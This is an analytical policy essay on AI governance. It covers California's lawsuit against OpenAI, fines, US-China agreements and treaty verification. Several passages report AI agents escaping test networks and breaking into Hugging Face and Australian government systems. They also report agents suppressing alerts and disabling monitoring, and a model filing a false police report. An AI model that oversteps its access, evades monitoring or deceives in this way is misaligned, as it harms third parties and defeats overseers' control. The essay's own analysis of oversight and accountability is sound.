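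The complaint states that OpenAI also told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than it had disclosed publicly. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The state does not know how serious most of them were and blames OpenAI, which it accuses of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages about selected incidents (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

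The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it acquired unfairly, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation. The order would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when the news organisations reported the filing.

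OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company's response to the attack was extensive and transparent, and that it would keep working constructively with the attorney general. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar break-ins. Pointing to other developers is a weak defence against the deception claim, which concerns what OpenAI said about its own tests. It may be a stronger defence against the nuisance claim, because a judge who finds that every developer has the same problem may hesitate to treat one of them as uniquely dangerous.

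The nuisance claim is also harder to predict. After California courts held former makers of lead paint responsible for a public nuisance, the companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million towards removing the paint from homes. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against an opioid manufacturer, partly because it thought the doctrine did not suit the sale of lawful products. Both cases concerned harm that many people had already suffered, while California is asking its courts to apply the doctrine mainly to a risk of future harm.

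Florida tried this combination before California. In June 2026, it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users, alleging deceptive practices and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation and named Sam Altman personally as a defendant. Personal liability might influence an executive more than a fine the company could easily pay.

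A state also has money at stake when it takes action against its largest AI companies. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but an order that seriously slowed OpenAI could reduce the state's tax revenue.

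### The Australian health data

California alleges that in June 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents gained access to non-public data on Australian government websites. One was a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell Australia promptly. The BBC and The New York Times reported on the access on 23 September, about three months after it happened.

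The reporting duties in American frontier AI laws would not have filled this gap, because they require developers to report to the states' own agencies and give foreign governments no right to hear about an incident. Australia's data breach law requires the organisation that holds people's data to notify them of a breach. That organisation cannot warn anyone about a breach it has not noticed, and the developer whose agents caused the breach has no such duty under that law. In the meantime, officials who found the traces themselves might have suspected a foreign intelligence service.

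OpenAI said in the autumn that it had notified affected organisations as part of a wider review of its models' activity. The review also found that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Reviewing old records is valuable, but the warning can come too late for the victim to limit the damage. A rule requiring developers to notify the owner of any system their agents enter without permission, within days of discovering the entry, would be simple to write and would reveal little about the model.

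### Federal and European inquiries

On 30 September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it. The Commission can act against deceptive statements in every state, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It first obtains an order against the company and can then seek fines if the company breaks it.

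In Europe, the Commission has begun with requests for information. A request does not accuse a developer of anything, but under the AI Act the Commission can fine a developer for refusing to answer or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the Act's main safety duties. If Bonta's complaint is accurate, OpenAI has answered his subpoenas with little of substance, and he must now ask a court for more. An EU official who received the same answers could open a penalty case over them without first proving that a model was unsafe.

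### How large are the fines?

If OpenAI really has revenue of $70 billion a year, it takes in about $133,000 a minute ($70 billion ÷ 525,600 minutes). The table compares some possible penalties with that rate.

| Penalty | Calculation | Time in which OpenAI takes in as much |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | Maximum of $1 million | 7.5 minutes |
| A repeat violation in New York or Illinois, from 2027 | Maximum of $3 million | 23 minutes |
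| California's suit, if each of 80 incidents counts once against both named defendants | 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000 | 3 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% × $70 billion = $2.1 billion | 11 days |

Even at the lower reported revenue of $40 billion a year, OpenAI would take in $1 million, the maximum fine under SB 53, in 13 minutes. Anthropic could cover the same fine with about eight minutes of revenue, based on Reuters' August report that its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion.

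Rapid growth also makes the European penalty smaller relative to current revenue, because the penalty depends on turnover in the previous financial year. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. On that figure, a fine imposed in 2026 could be at most about $600 million (3% × $20 billion), or roughly three days of revenue at the 2026 rate.

California's suit could cost OpenAI much more than the table shows, because the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, counting separate communications as separate violations. If a court found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted one violation per customer, the maximum penalty would be 1,000,000 × $2,500 = $2.5 billion per defendant.

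A court order could cost a developer even more. If a judge stopped OpenAI from selling its products for one week, the company would lose about $1.3 billion in revenue ($70 billion ÷ 52), more than 1,300 times SB 53's maximum fine. Even an order that only delayed one model could cost more than the fine, because a rival could win customers during the delay. Developers therefore have more reason to fear orders that stop a test or a release than most of the fines available.

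### Can punishment deter a disaster?

A company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and its AI has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster. Also suppose a safeguard costing $20 billion a year would halve that chance.

- For society, the safeguard is worth 0.5% × $10 trillion = $50 billion a year, far more than it costs.
- For the company, it is worth at most 0.5% × $1 trillion = $5 billion a year, because a court can take no more than the company's whole value.

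The developer would therefore save money by going without the safeguard, even if courts always found it liable and collected everything it owned. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance is a common remedy, since an insurer that must pay for the damage can insist on precautions, but it may not work here. In November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits drew up against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

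In the worst cases, punishment fails. After human extinction, there would be no courts or plaintiffs. If people lost control of AI systems, courts might survive but be unable to enforce their judgments. A dictator who used AI to seize power would control the courts. If the victims of an s-risk were AI systems, they would have no right to sue under present law. A developer's staff would also suffer in most of these disasters, which gives them a reason to be careful, but teams in the race models described earlier have the same fear and still cut safety to win.

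The law can get around this problem by penalising a missing precaution before it leads to harm, just as it punishes drunk drivers who have not hit anyone. Small incidents give officials a chance to do this. The nonprofits' complaint lists several from 2026, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and an Anthropic model's false report to the Philadelphia police. A court that looked only at the damage would award very little for a false report. The same failure of control would be far more serious in a system that could attack a power grid, so the penalty should reflect the failure as well as the damage.

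California's suit follows this reasoning in seeking monitoring and secure test environments. But judges would have to decide how much security is enough, and a contested case can take years, during which OpenAI will probably train several more generations of models. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict a model without winning a trial, although the provider can challenge the decision in court. Both approaches also need a small failure to act on, and a system that can hide its behaviour until nobody can stop it might not produce one.

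### Does candour make a developer easier to sue?

Much of the evidence against developers comes from their own statements and reports. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. The nonprofits build much of their introduction from the defendants' warnings, which they want a court to act on. They quote Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

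The two claims in California's suit, deception and nuisance, give developers opposite incentives to be candid about risks. If a developer publicly says "we do not monitor all our test agents, and some may escape", it is hard to accuse it of promising constant oversight, so the statement helps protect it from a deception claim. In a nuisance case, the same statement is evidence that the developer knew of the danger and continued. A lawyer worried about both claims would probably advise the company to say nothing.

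Candour inside the company can also hurt it. The complaint against OpenAI quotes a warning by current and former employees that AI could bring "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". It also accuses the company of discouraging staff from speaking up about safety. Managers have one more reason to discourage frank messages if any of them may end up in a lawsuit.

So far the fear of lawsuits has not stopped OpenAI from publishing. After Bonta served his subpoena, but before he sued, OpenAI published both of the reports he uses. But it reported fewer incidents publicly than it did to the state. Even when they risk lawsuits, developers still have reasons to publish, such as scientific credit and the trust of business customers. Securities law adds another, because a company that sells shares to the public can be liable for leaving serious risks out of its prospectus.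 This explains why Anthropic wrote about uninsurable catastrophes in a document that its opponents could read.

Developers will be least inclined to volunteer evidence of incidents that nobody else has noticed, which are the ones officials most need to hear about. Under a legal duty to report, developers can't stay silent about the problems they find, but they must still choose to look for them. American aviation regulators also offer an incentive. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA scheme can usually avoid a penalty, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. A similar rule for AI could waive fines for incidents that a developer reports within 72 hours, while leaving it liable for any damage and for false statements about its safeguards. Most of the fines are small, so states would give up little by waiving them. Developers might want more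 in return, such as a bar on using the reports as evidence in private lawsuits. That would be a bigger concession, because it could leave the victims of an attack with less proof.

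## What have states agreed with one another about AI safety?

States have mostly agreed to talk about AI safety. They have signed declarations of shared concern, asked their testing bodies to work together and written one treaty. In September 2026, the United States and China also agreed to open a communication line for emergencies. States are bound only by what they consent to, so although California can take OpenAI to court, no court can compel the United States or China to answer to the other for what its AI systems do.

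### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At a summit in Britain in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and agreed to study the risks together and meet again. In Seoul six months later, ten countries and the EU endorsed closer cooperation between their AI safety institutes. A larger group of ministers agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe risks, but China did not sign their statement.

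In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this commitment, but it is narrow, and neither can check whether the other keeps it.

Later summits paid less attention to catastrophes. The United States refused to sign the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025. About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but it is voluntary and does not require states to test models or report accidents. It deals mostly with access to AI, skills and economic growth.

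### Institutes, a convention and the United Nations

The technical work between governments is more specific. Nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, and a year later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members compare methods and run joint tests. In a 2025 exercise, they tested how AI agents handled fraud, leaks of sensitive data and hacking tasks, partly to learn how a test's set-up affects its results. Members do not have to give each other access to their developers' models, and China is not a member.

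The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, wrote the only binding treaty. States that ratify its convention on AI must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess risks, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The convention comes closest to addressing lasting tyranny among the worst-case outcomes. But it exempts national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect national security, and generally leaves out research on systems not yet in use, where a loss of control might begin. The United States signed it in September 2024 but has not ratified it.

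The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarise evidence but may not prescribe policy, and military AI is outside their remit. When the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The first dialogue was set for Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027.

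| Agreement | What a state commits itself to do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley and Seoul declarations, 2023–24 | Study risks together, support safety institutes, keep meeting | None |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands | None; both governments published it |
| Network of institutes, 2024 | Compare test methods and take part in joint exercises | None |
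| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Protect rights and democracy from harmful uses of AI, with wide exemptions | Binding on states that ratify it, once in force |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | Nothing specific; states may attend the dialogue and use the panel's reports | None |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Cooperate voluntarily on access, skills and trustworthy AI | None |
| US–China dialogue and channel, September 2026 | Exchange views on risks and benefits; set up a line for AI incidents | None; both governments published it |
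| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Keep humans involved in military decisions, by the American account | None; no published text |

The agreements that many states have signed require little of them. The Paris Call of November 2026 goes further, but it was not signed by the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are based.

### How Washington and Beijing came to agree on a channel

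The United States and China first held official talks on AI in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American side treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing security risks, while China saw them more as part of an effort to steady the whole relationship. That difference could matter in a crisis, because a government that regards a channel as a sign of good relations may be tempted to close it when relations are bad, just when both sides need it.

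More than two years then passed without a second official dialogue. Xiao called this remarkable given the pace of AI development (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said during the visit that the two countries would also set up a protocol to keep hostile non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026).

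On 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries had established a dialogue and agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's government confirmed both points the next day. The two governments' statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word on substance. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

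The US and China differed on what to call the technology. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept using the term "artificial intelligence". The dispute is trivial, but it is a reason to be cautious when an American official describes what Xi accepted in private.

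Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also warned against illusions about the differences between the countries. World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*, citing CNBC, reported that he did not commit to limiting AI development.

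Exchanging test methods could be useful and would not require much trust. If American testers had found a way to tell when a model was behaving well only because it recognised a test, Chinese developers could use it on their own models, and the United States would lose little of its lead. Some tests would be too dangerous to share, however, because a weapon-maker could learn what to ask from a good set of questions about pathogens. The two countries are much less likely to exchange models. In June, the US government briefly barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's most capable models, and it accuses Chinese companies of copying American ones.

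### What each government has confirmed

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Chinese account of the meeting included a joint pledge to cooperate more on AI. The United States had not published its own account when Bloomberg reported on the talks in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, published in The Straits Times. A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI.

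| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Covers risks and benefits; next exchange by November | Covers risks and benefits; next exchange in November |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish it | Agreed to establish it |
| Exchange of testing practice | Bessent "expects" it | Not among the points announced in September |
| Military decisions | Humans always involved, according to Bessent | Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, with no mention of military decisions |
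| Regulation | Trump says both leaders want "moderate regulations" for safety | A pledge of more cooperation on AI |

The first two rows are based on statements published by both sides. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement, so the evidence for it is Bessent's word. The Chinese wording in the table comes from the state news agency Xinhua, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites alongside Bessent's claim. In that wording, Xi recommends a goal but does not report that both presidents had adopted a rule.

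Bessent may well be right. He sat beside Trump as the meeting opened, and Trump told reporters that the leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). But an unwritten understanding is easy to deny or reinterpret. If a Chinese general were to order a fully autonomous attack, Washington could not point to any text that Beijing had accepted. The narrower nuclear commitment of 2024 is harder to deny or reinterpret because both governments put it in writing.

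### What the military understanding would require

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes an interview in which Bessent described the understanding in three ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human being involved.

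These rules differ. Some warships already carry guns that automatically find and shoot down incoming missiles, because a sailor would be too slow. Such a gun would break the first rule unless switching it on counts as involvement. It wouldn't break either of the other rules unless its fire counted as a major action. If a general orders an invasion and leaves a swarm of drones to choose its own targets for a week, the order satisfies the third rule, even though machines make nearly all the decisions to kill.

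"Involved" is just as vague. An officer with ten minutes to study a recommended target and the power to reject it has some control, but one who must approve 50 targets in that time has 12 seconds for each and will probably approve whatever the system recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines in this way unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He also said that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents, and a human check would make those decisions somewhat slower.

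TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be very hard in any case, because an autonomous drone and a remotely piloted one can look identical from outside.

### When one country's agents enter the other's power grid

The incident channel deals with a danger closer to recent experience. After the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how Washington or Beijing could assure the other, in a similar case, that it was not attacking deliberately (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

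Suppose an American developer is testing a model's hacking skills over a weekend. Hundreds of agents escape from the test network, and some of them enter the control system of a power company in eastern China. Engineers there see a fast, coordinated intrusion from rented American servers. They cannot tell whether it comes from agents trying to score well on a badly designed test or from an American military unit preparing a blackout. If Chinese commanders believe it is the military, they may decide to retaliate before the power fails. A misjudgment like this can lead rational rivals into a war neither wants. The channel could prevent it only if the two governments had settled four things in advance.

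The two states would first have to define an incident. If the definition required physical damage, neither would call until the damage was done. If it covered every unauthorised entry, the line would fill with complaints about spying, which both states do on purpose and would not admit to. A workable definition might be any AI system that enters power, water, hospital or military networks without its own government's authorisation, whether or not it does damage. That would leave state-authorised spying to other channels and still catch this case early. The only public description is Bessent's phrase "serious incidents". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear which events would justify using the line.

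Someone with enough authority also has to answer. Bessent led the American preparations, but a Treasury official may know little about an intrusion into a power grid, and the people who can stop the agents work for the developer. Each end would therefore need a list of duty engineers at its own country's developers. Officials also need political permission to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Neither government has said publicly who will staff the AI channel.

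A quick answer is hard to arrange because the government that receives the call may not know what has happened. OpenAI needed a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The reporting laws would not help much, since California's usual 15-day deadline is far too long for a crisis and China's rules on generative AI do not cover models that the public cannot use. A realistic arrangement might allow an hour to acknowledge a call and a day to establish whether any domestic developer has lost control of its agents. It would work only if each government could get an answer from its own companies within that day. Neither country has announced any deadline.

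Finally, an attacker would also claim that the intrusion was an accident, so Beijing would need evidence that an attacker would not want to provide. The developer could stop the agents at an agreed minute, so that Chinese engineers saw the activity cease. It could also hand over a list of every machine the agents had entered and every password they had taken. A spy would lose valuable access by doing this, so the list would be more believable than a denial, although a spy could hand over only part of it. Full records would be more convincing still, but they might reveal how capable an unreleased model was or how the developer trained it. The September announcements contain nothing about evidence.

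In the opposite case, if Chinese agents were found in an American water system, an innocent explanation might be even harder to believe. Bessent said in the CNBC interview that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. An official who assumes this will probably treat a call from Beijing as a cover story.

None of the four matters is public, and it is not clear that the line is working. The White House gave no start date in September (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). A week after the announcement, the United States was still preparing to propose an emergency notification system (Brown, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, 2026). Some of the details may exist in private, and there are good reasons not to publish a duty officer's telephone number. But keeping the definition of an incident secret would defeat its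 purpose, because developers need it to recognise one.

### Human control without a slowdown

The United States and China both say they want humans to stay in control of AI, and neither has offered to slow its development. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, a day or so before he spoke of joint guardrails with China. These positions are compatible if he objects to international bodies with authority over American companies but accepts rules he personally negotiates with Xi. He set a limit on those rules too, telling a reporter that he was open to reasonable regulation but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

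Xi's language is more cautious. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that he told Trump the two countries should coordinate to prevent security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. But he did not propose a slower pace. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. This is again an American description of Chinese policy, but China's own plans are consistent with it. A government programme of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

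The phrase "human control" makes agreement easier because it covers several things. Bessent uses it to mean that a person takes part in military decisions, but it can also mean preventing a loss of control over the AI systems themselves. A state could put an officer in charge of every weapon while rushing to build a system that nobody can reliably stop. The first kind of control slows military action a little, but the second may require a developer to delay its best model until it understands how the model behaves. In the race models, that delay is the sacrifice close competitors are least willing to make, and the September and Shenzhen agreements do not require it.

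Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two countries start with narrow technical problems and leave red lines and limits on releases until they have built a minimum of trust. It also recommends negotiating export controls separately. Events in November give some support to keeping them separate. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and the leaders still discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen three days later. The AI channel might have failed that week if it had depended on a deal over chips.

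The drawback is that trust between governments takes years to grow, while the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has recently doubled every few months. The present goodwill also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. The Straits Times reported that Trump assured Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would avoid trouble while the two of them were running things, but Trump has about two years left in office. A written procedure with named offices on both sides would have a better chance of outlasting his presidency.

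The next opportunity to write a joint statement is the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to АиФ's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Tariffs and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January, will also take up the leaders' attention. China has not confirmed Bessent's account, but even one joint sentence on military decisions would do so.

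## Could states check a stricter agreement?

Researchers have drafted several stricter agreements, which would limit how capable AI systems become. A state that signed one would want proof that its rival was complying, and engineers have begun to build tools that could provide it.

### What the proposals would ban

A cap on training compute forbids anyone from training a model with more than an agreed number of operations. A developer can calculate in advance how many operations a training run will use, and an inspector can estimate the total from the number of chips and how long they ran. By contrast, nobody can reliably predict before training a model what it will be able to do.

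A red line instead bans a specific use or ability, regardless of the amount of compute. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on such bans by the end of 2026. Examples include giving an AI system the power to launch nuclear weapons and letting one copy itself without human permission. With a few weeks left, governments have not agreed on a list. Red lines address the dangers more directly than a compute cap, but they are harder to check, because inspectors need access to a model to find out whether it can copy itself. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes shared warning signs tied to enforceable brakes. For example, two states might agree that a developer must stop training a model if it breaks out of a standard test network in more than 10% of attempts.

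Under a joint slowdown, developers would keep building new models but at an agreed pace. In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The statement does not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Its signatories think that a slowdown may become necessary and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" for one (Fortune, 2026).

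A slowdown by one country would not last long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. Factories would switch from chips that can train frontier models to "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. People could keep using today's AI, and governments would eventually phase out the older chips.

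### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes superintelligence could kill everyone. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They want to prevent anyone from building it until researchers have shown how to do so safely, which could take decades.

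The draft divides training runs by size:

- Above 10^24 operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must submit its code and data and use only approved methods. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, must approve the run in writing.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train without permission.

The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and would have outlawed DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. The limit for further training of existing models is lower still, at 10^23 operations.

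Within 120 days, states would also have to move every large cluster of AI chips to a declared site, where inspectors could monitor it continuously. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also bans research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

The United States and China would run the treaty through a council on which each had a veto, with a technical body to coordinate inspections. If a state defied the treaty, the others could begin with diplomacy and sanctions and escalate to disrupting that state's AI project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead and risk leaking secrets, but they think the alternative is worse.

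| Proposal | What it would ban | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Training above an agreed number of operations | States or an international body |
| Red lines | Named uses or abilities | Not settled; testers would need access to models |
| Joint slowdown | Development faster than an agreed pace | Not settled; Amodei suggests evaluators inside companies |
| Hardwired pause | Production of chips that can train frontier models | Governments that control the chip supply chain |
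| MIRI draft treaty | Training above 10^24 operations, large undeclared clusters, some research | American and Chinese inspectors, coordinated by a technical body |

### From a chip's sale to the work it does

Suppose two states agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^26 operations. To check that the other complies, each has to find out where the other's AI chips are and what they are being used for.

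Inspectors could track advanced AI chips from the factory, because very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each new chip's serial number and follow it through sales records to a data centre. Chips sold before such a register existed are harder to trace.

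Analysts can then use satellite images to look for undeclared data centres. A site with more than 10,000 H100s usually has a large footprint, an electrical substation and a distinctive heat signature. Officials can also compare a building's electricity use with its stated purpose. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to aluminium smelters, which use about as much power as these data centres, to check that nobody has secretly converted one into a data centre.

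Inspectors at a data centre count the chips, check their serial numbers against the register and look for signs of tampering. They cannot see what a chip is computing, so they need a record of its work. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described how to produce one, and many later proposals build on that design.

Training constantly changes a model's weights, and his method relies on this. At random moments, software built into the chip copies the weights in its memory and computes a hash, a short code that is practically impossible to produce from any other data. The chip stores the hash, and the chip's owner keeps the copy. The owner must also keep a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights.

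When inspectors find a hash of a model's weights on a chip, they ask the owner which training run the weights came from. They then repeat parts of that run to check whether it leads to those weights. Shavit thinks it would be very difficult for an owner to invent an innocent training run that produces exactly the same weights. A genuine transcript of the run shows how much compute the owner used.

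Inspectors need to examine only a random sample of chips. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's chips and left evidence on each of them, checking 230 chips would give a 90% chance of finding at least one. If the run used only 0.01%, inspectors would need to check about 23,000. Shavit calculated that in a world with 10 million H100s, a 90% chance of catching a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations within a month of its end would take about 6,000 chip inspections a year. For a run the size of the one that trained the 2020 model GPT-3, about 3 × 10^23 operations, the same chance would take 2.4 million inspections. He assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so catching the larger run would take about six inspectors and catching the smaller one more than 2,400.

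Inspectors could also attach devices to the cables and power supplies around the chips. Chips exchange far more data during training than when answering users' questions, so a device on the network cables can help inspectors tell the two apart. Power meters can show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity a cluster uses.

The last source of evidence is people, because a large secret project needs researchers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting the project in a year, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. With 50 people, it would be about 39%. The real chance could be much lower in a country that imprisons whistleblowers or picks only loyal staff, so a treaty would have to offer a confidential way to report, and probably a safe place to live afterwards.

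### Which methods exist now

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues combined these ideas into six layers: security features in the chips, devices on network cables, sensors for quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff. Each layer could in principle verify an agreement on its own, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six. They concluded that states could, with little preparation, start using the three layers that depend on people. A determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until engineers had solved several hard problems.

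| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and factory records | Usable now | Smuggled and older chips |
| Satellite images and power data | Usable now for large sites | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Visits to declared sites | Usable now, with the host's consent | Cannot show what a chip did last month |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, spying | Usable now | Depends on how loyal the staff are |
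| Power and current sensors | Early tests | Owners may disguise one kind of work as another |
| Devices on network cables | Research designs; the strongest need new hardware | Both sides must trust the device |
| Tamper-resistant records on chips | Some parts exist; strong versions need years | Owners have unlimited physical access to their chips |
| Joint electronic approval of training | No prototype | A state may refuse to respond |

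For the records on chips, Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that protection against a capable state that fears being caught would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions might take only months. In late 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that estimate, so they thought the work would still take two to five years. The last row comes from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which describes systems that would start a large training run only after every required party had signed it electronically.

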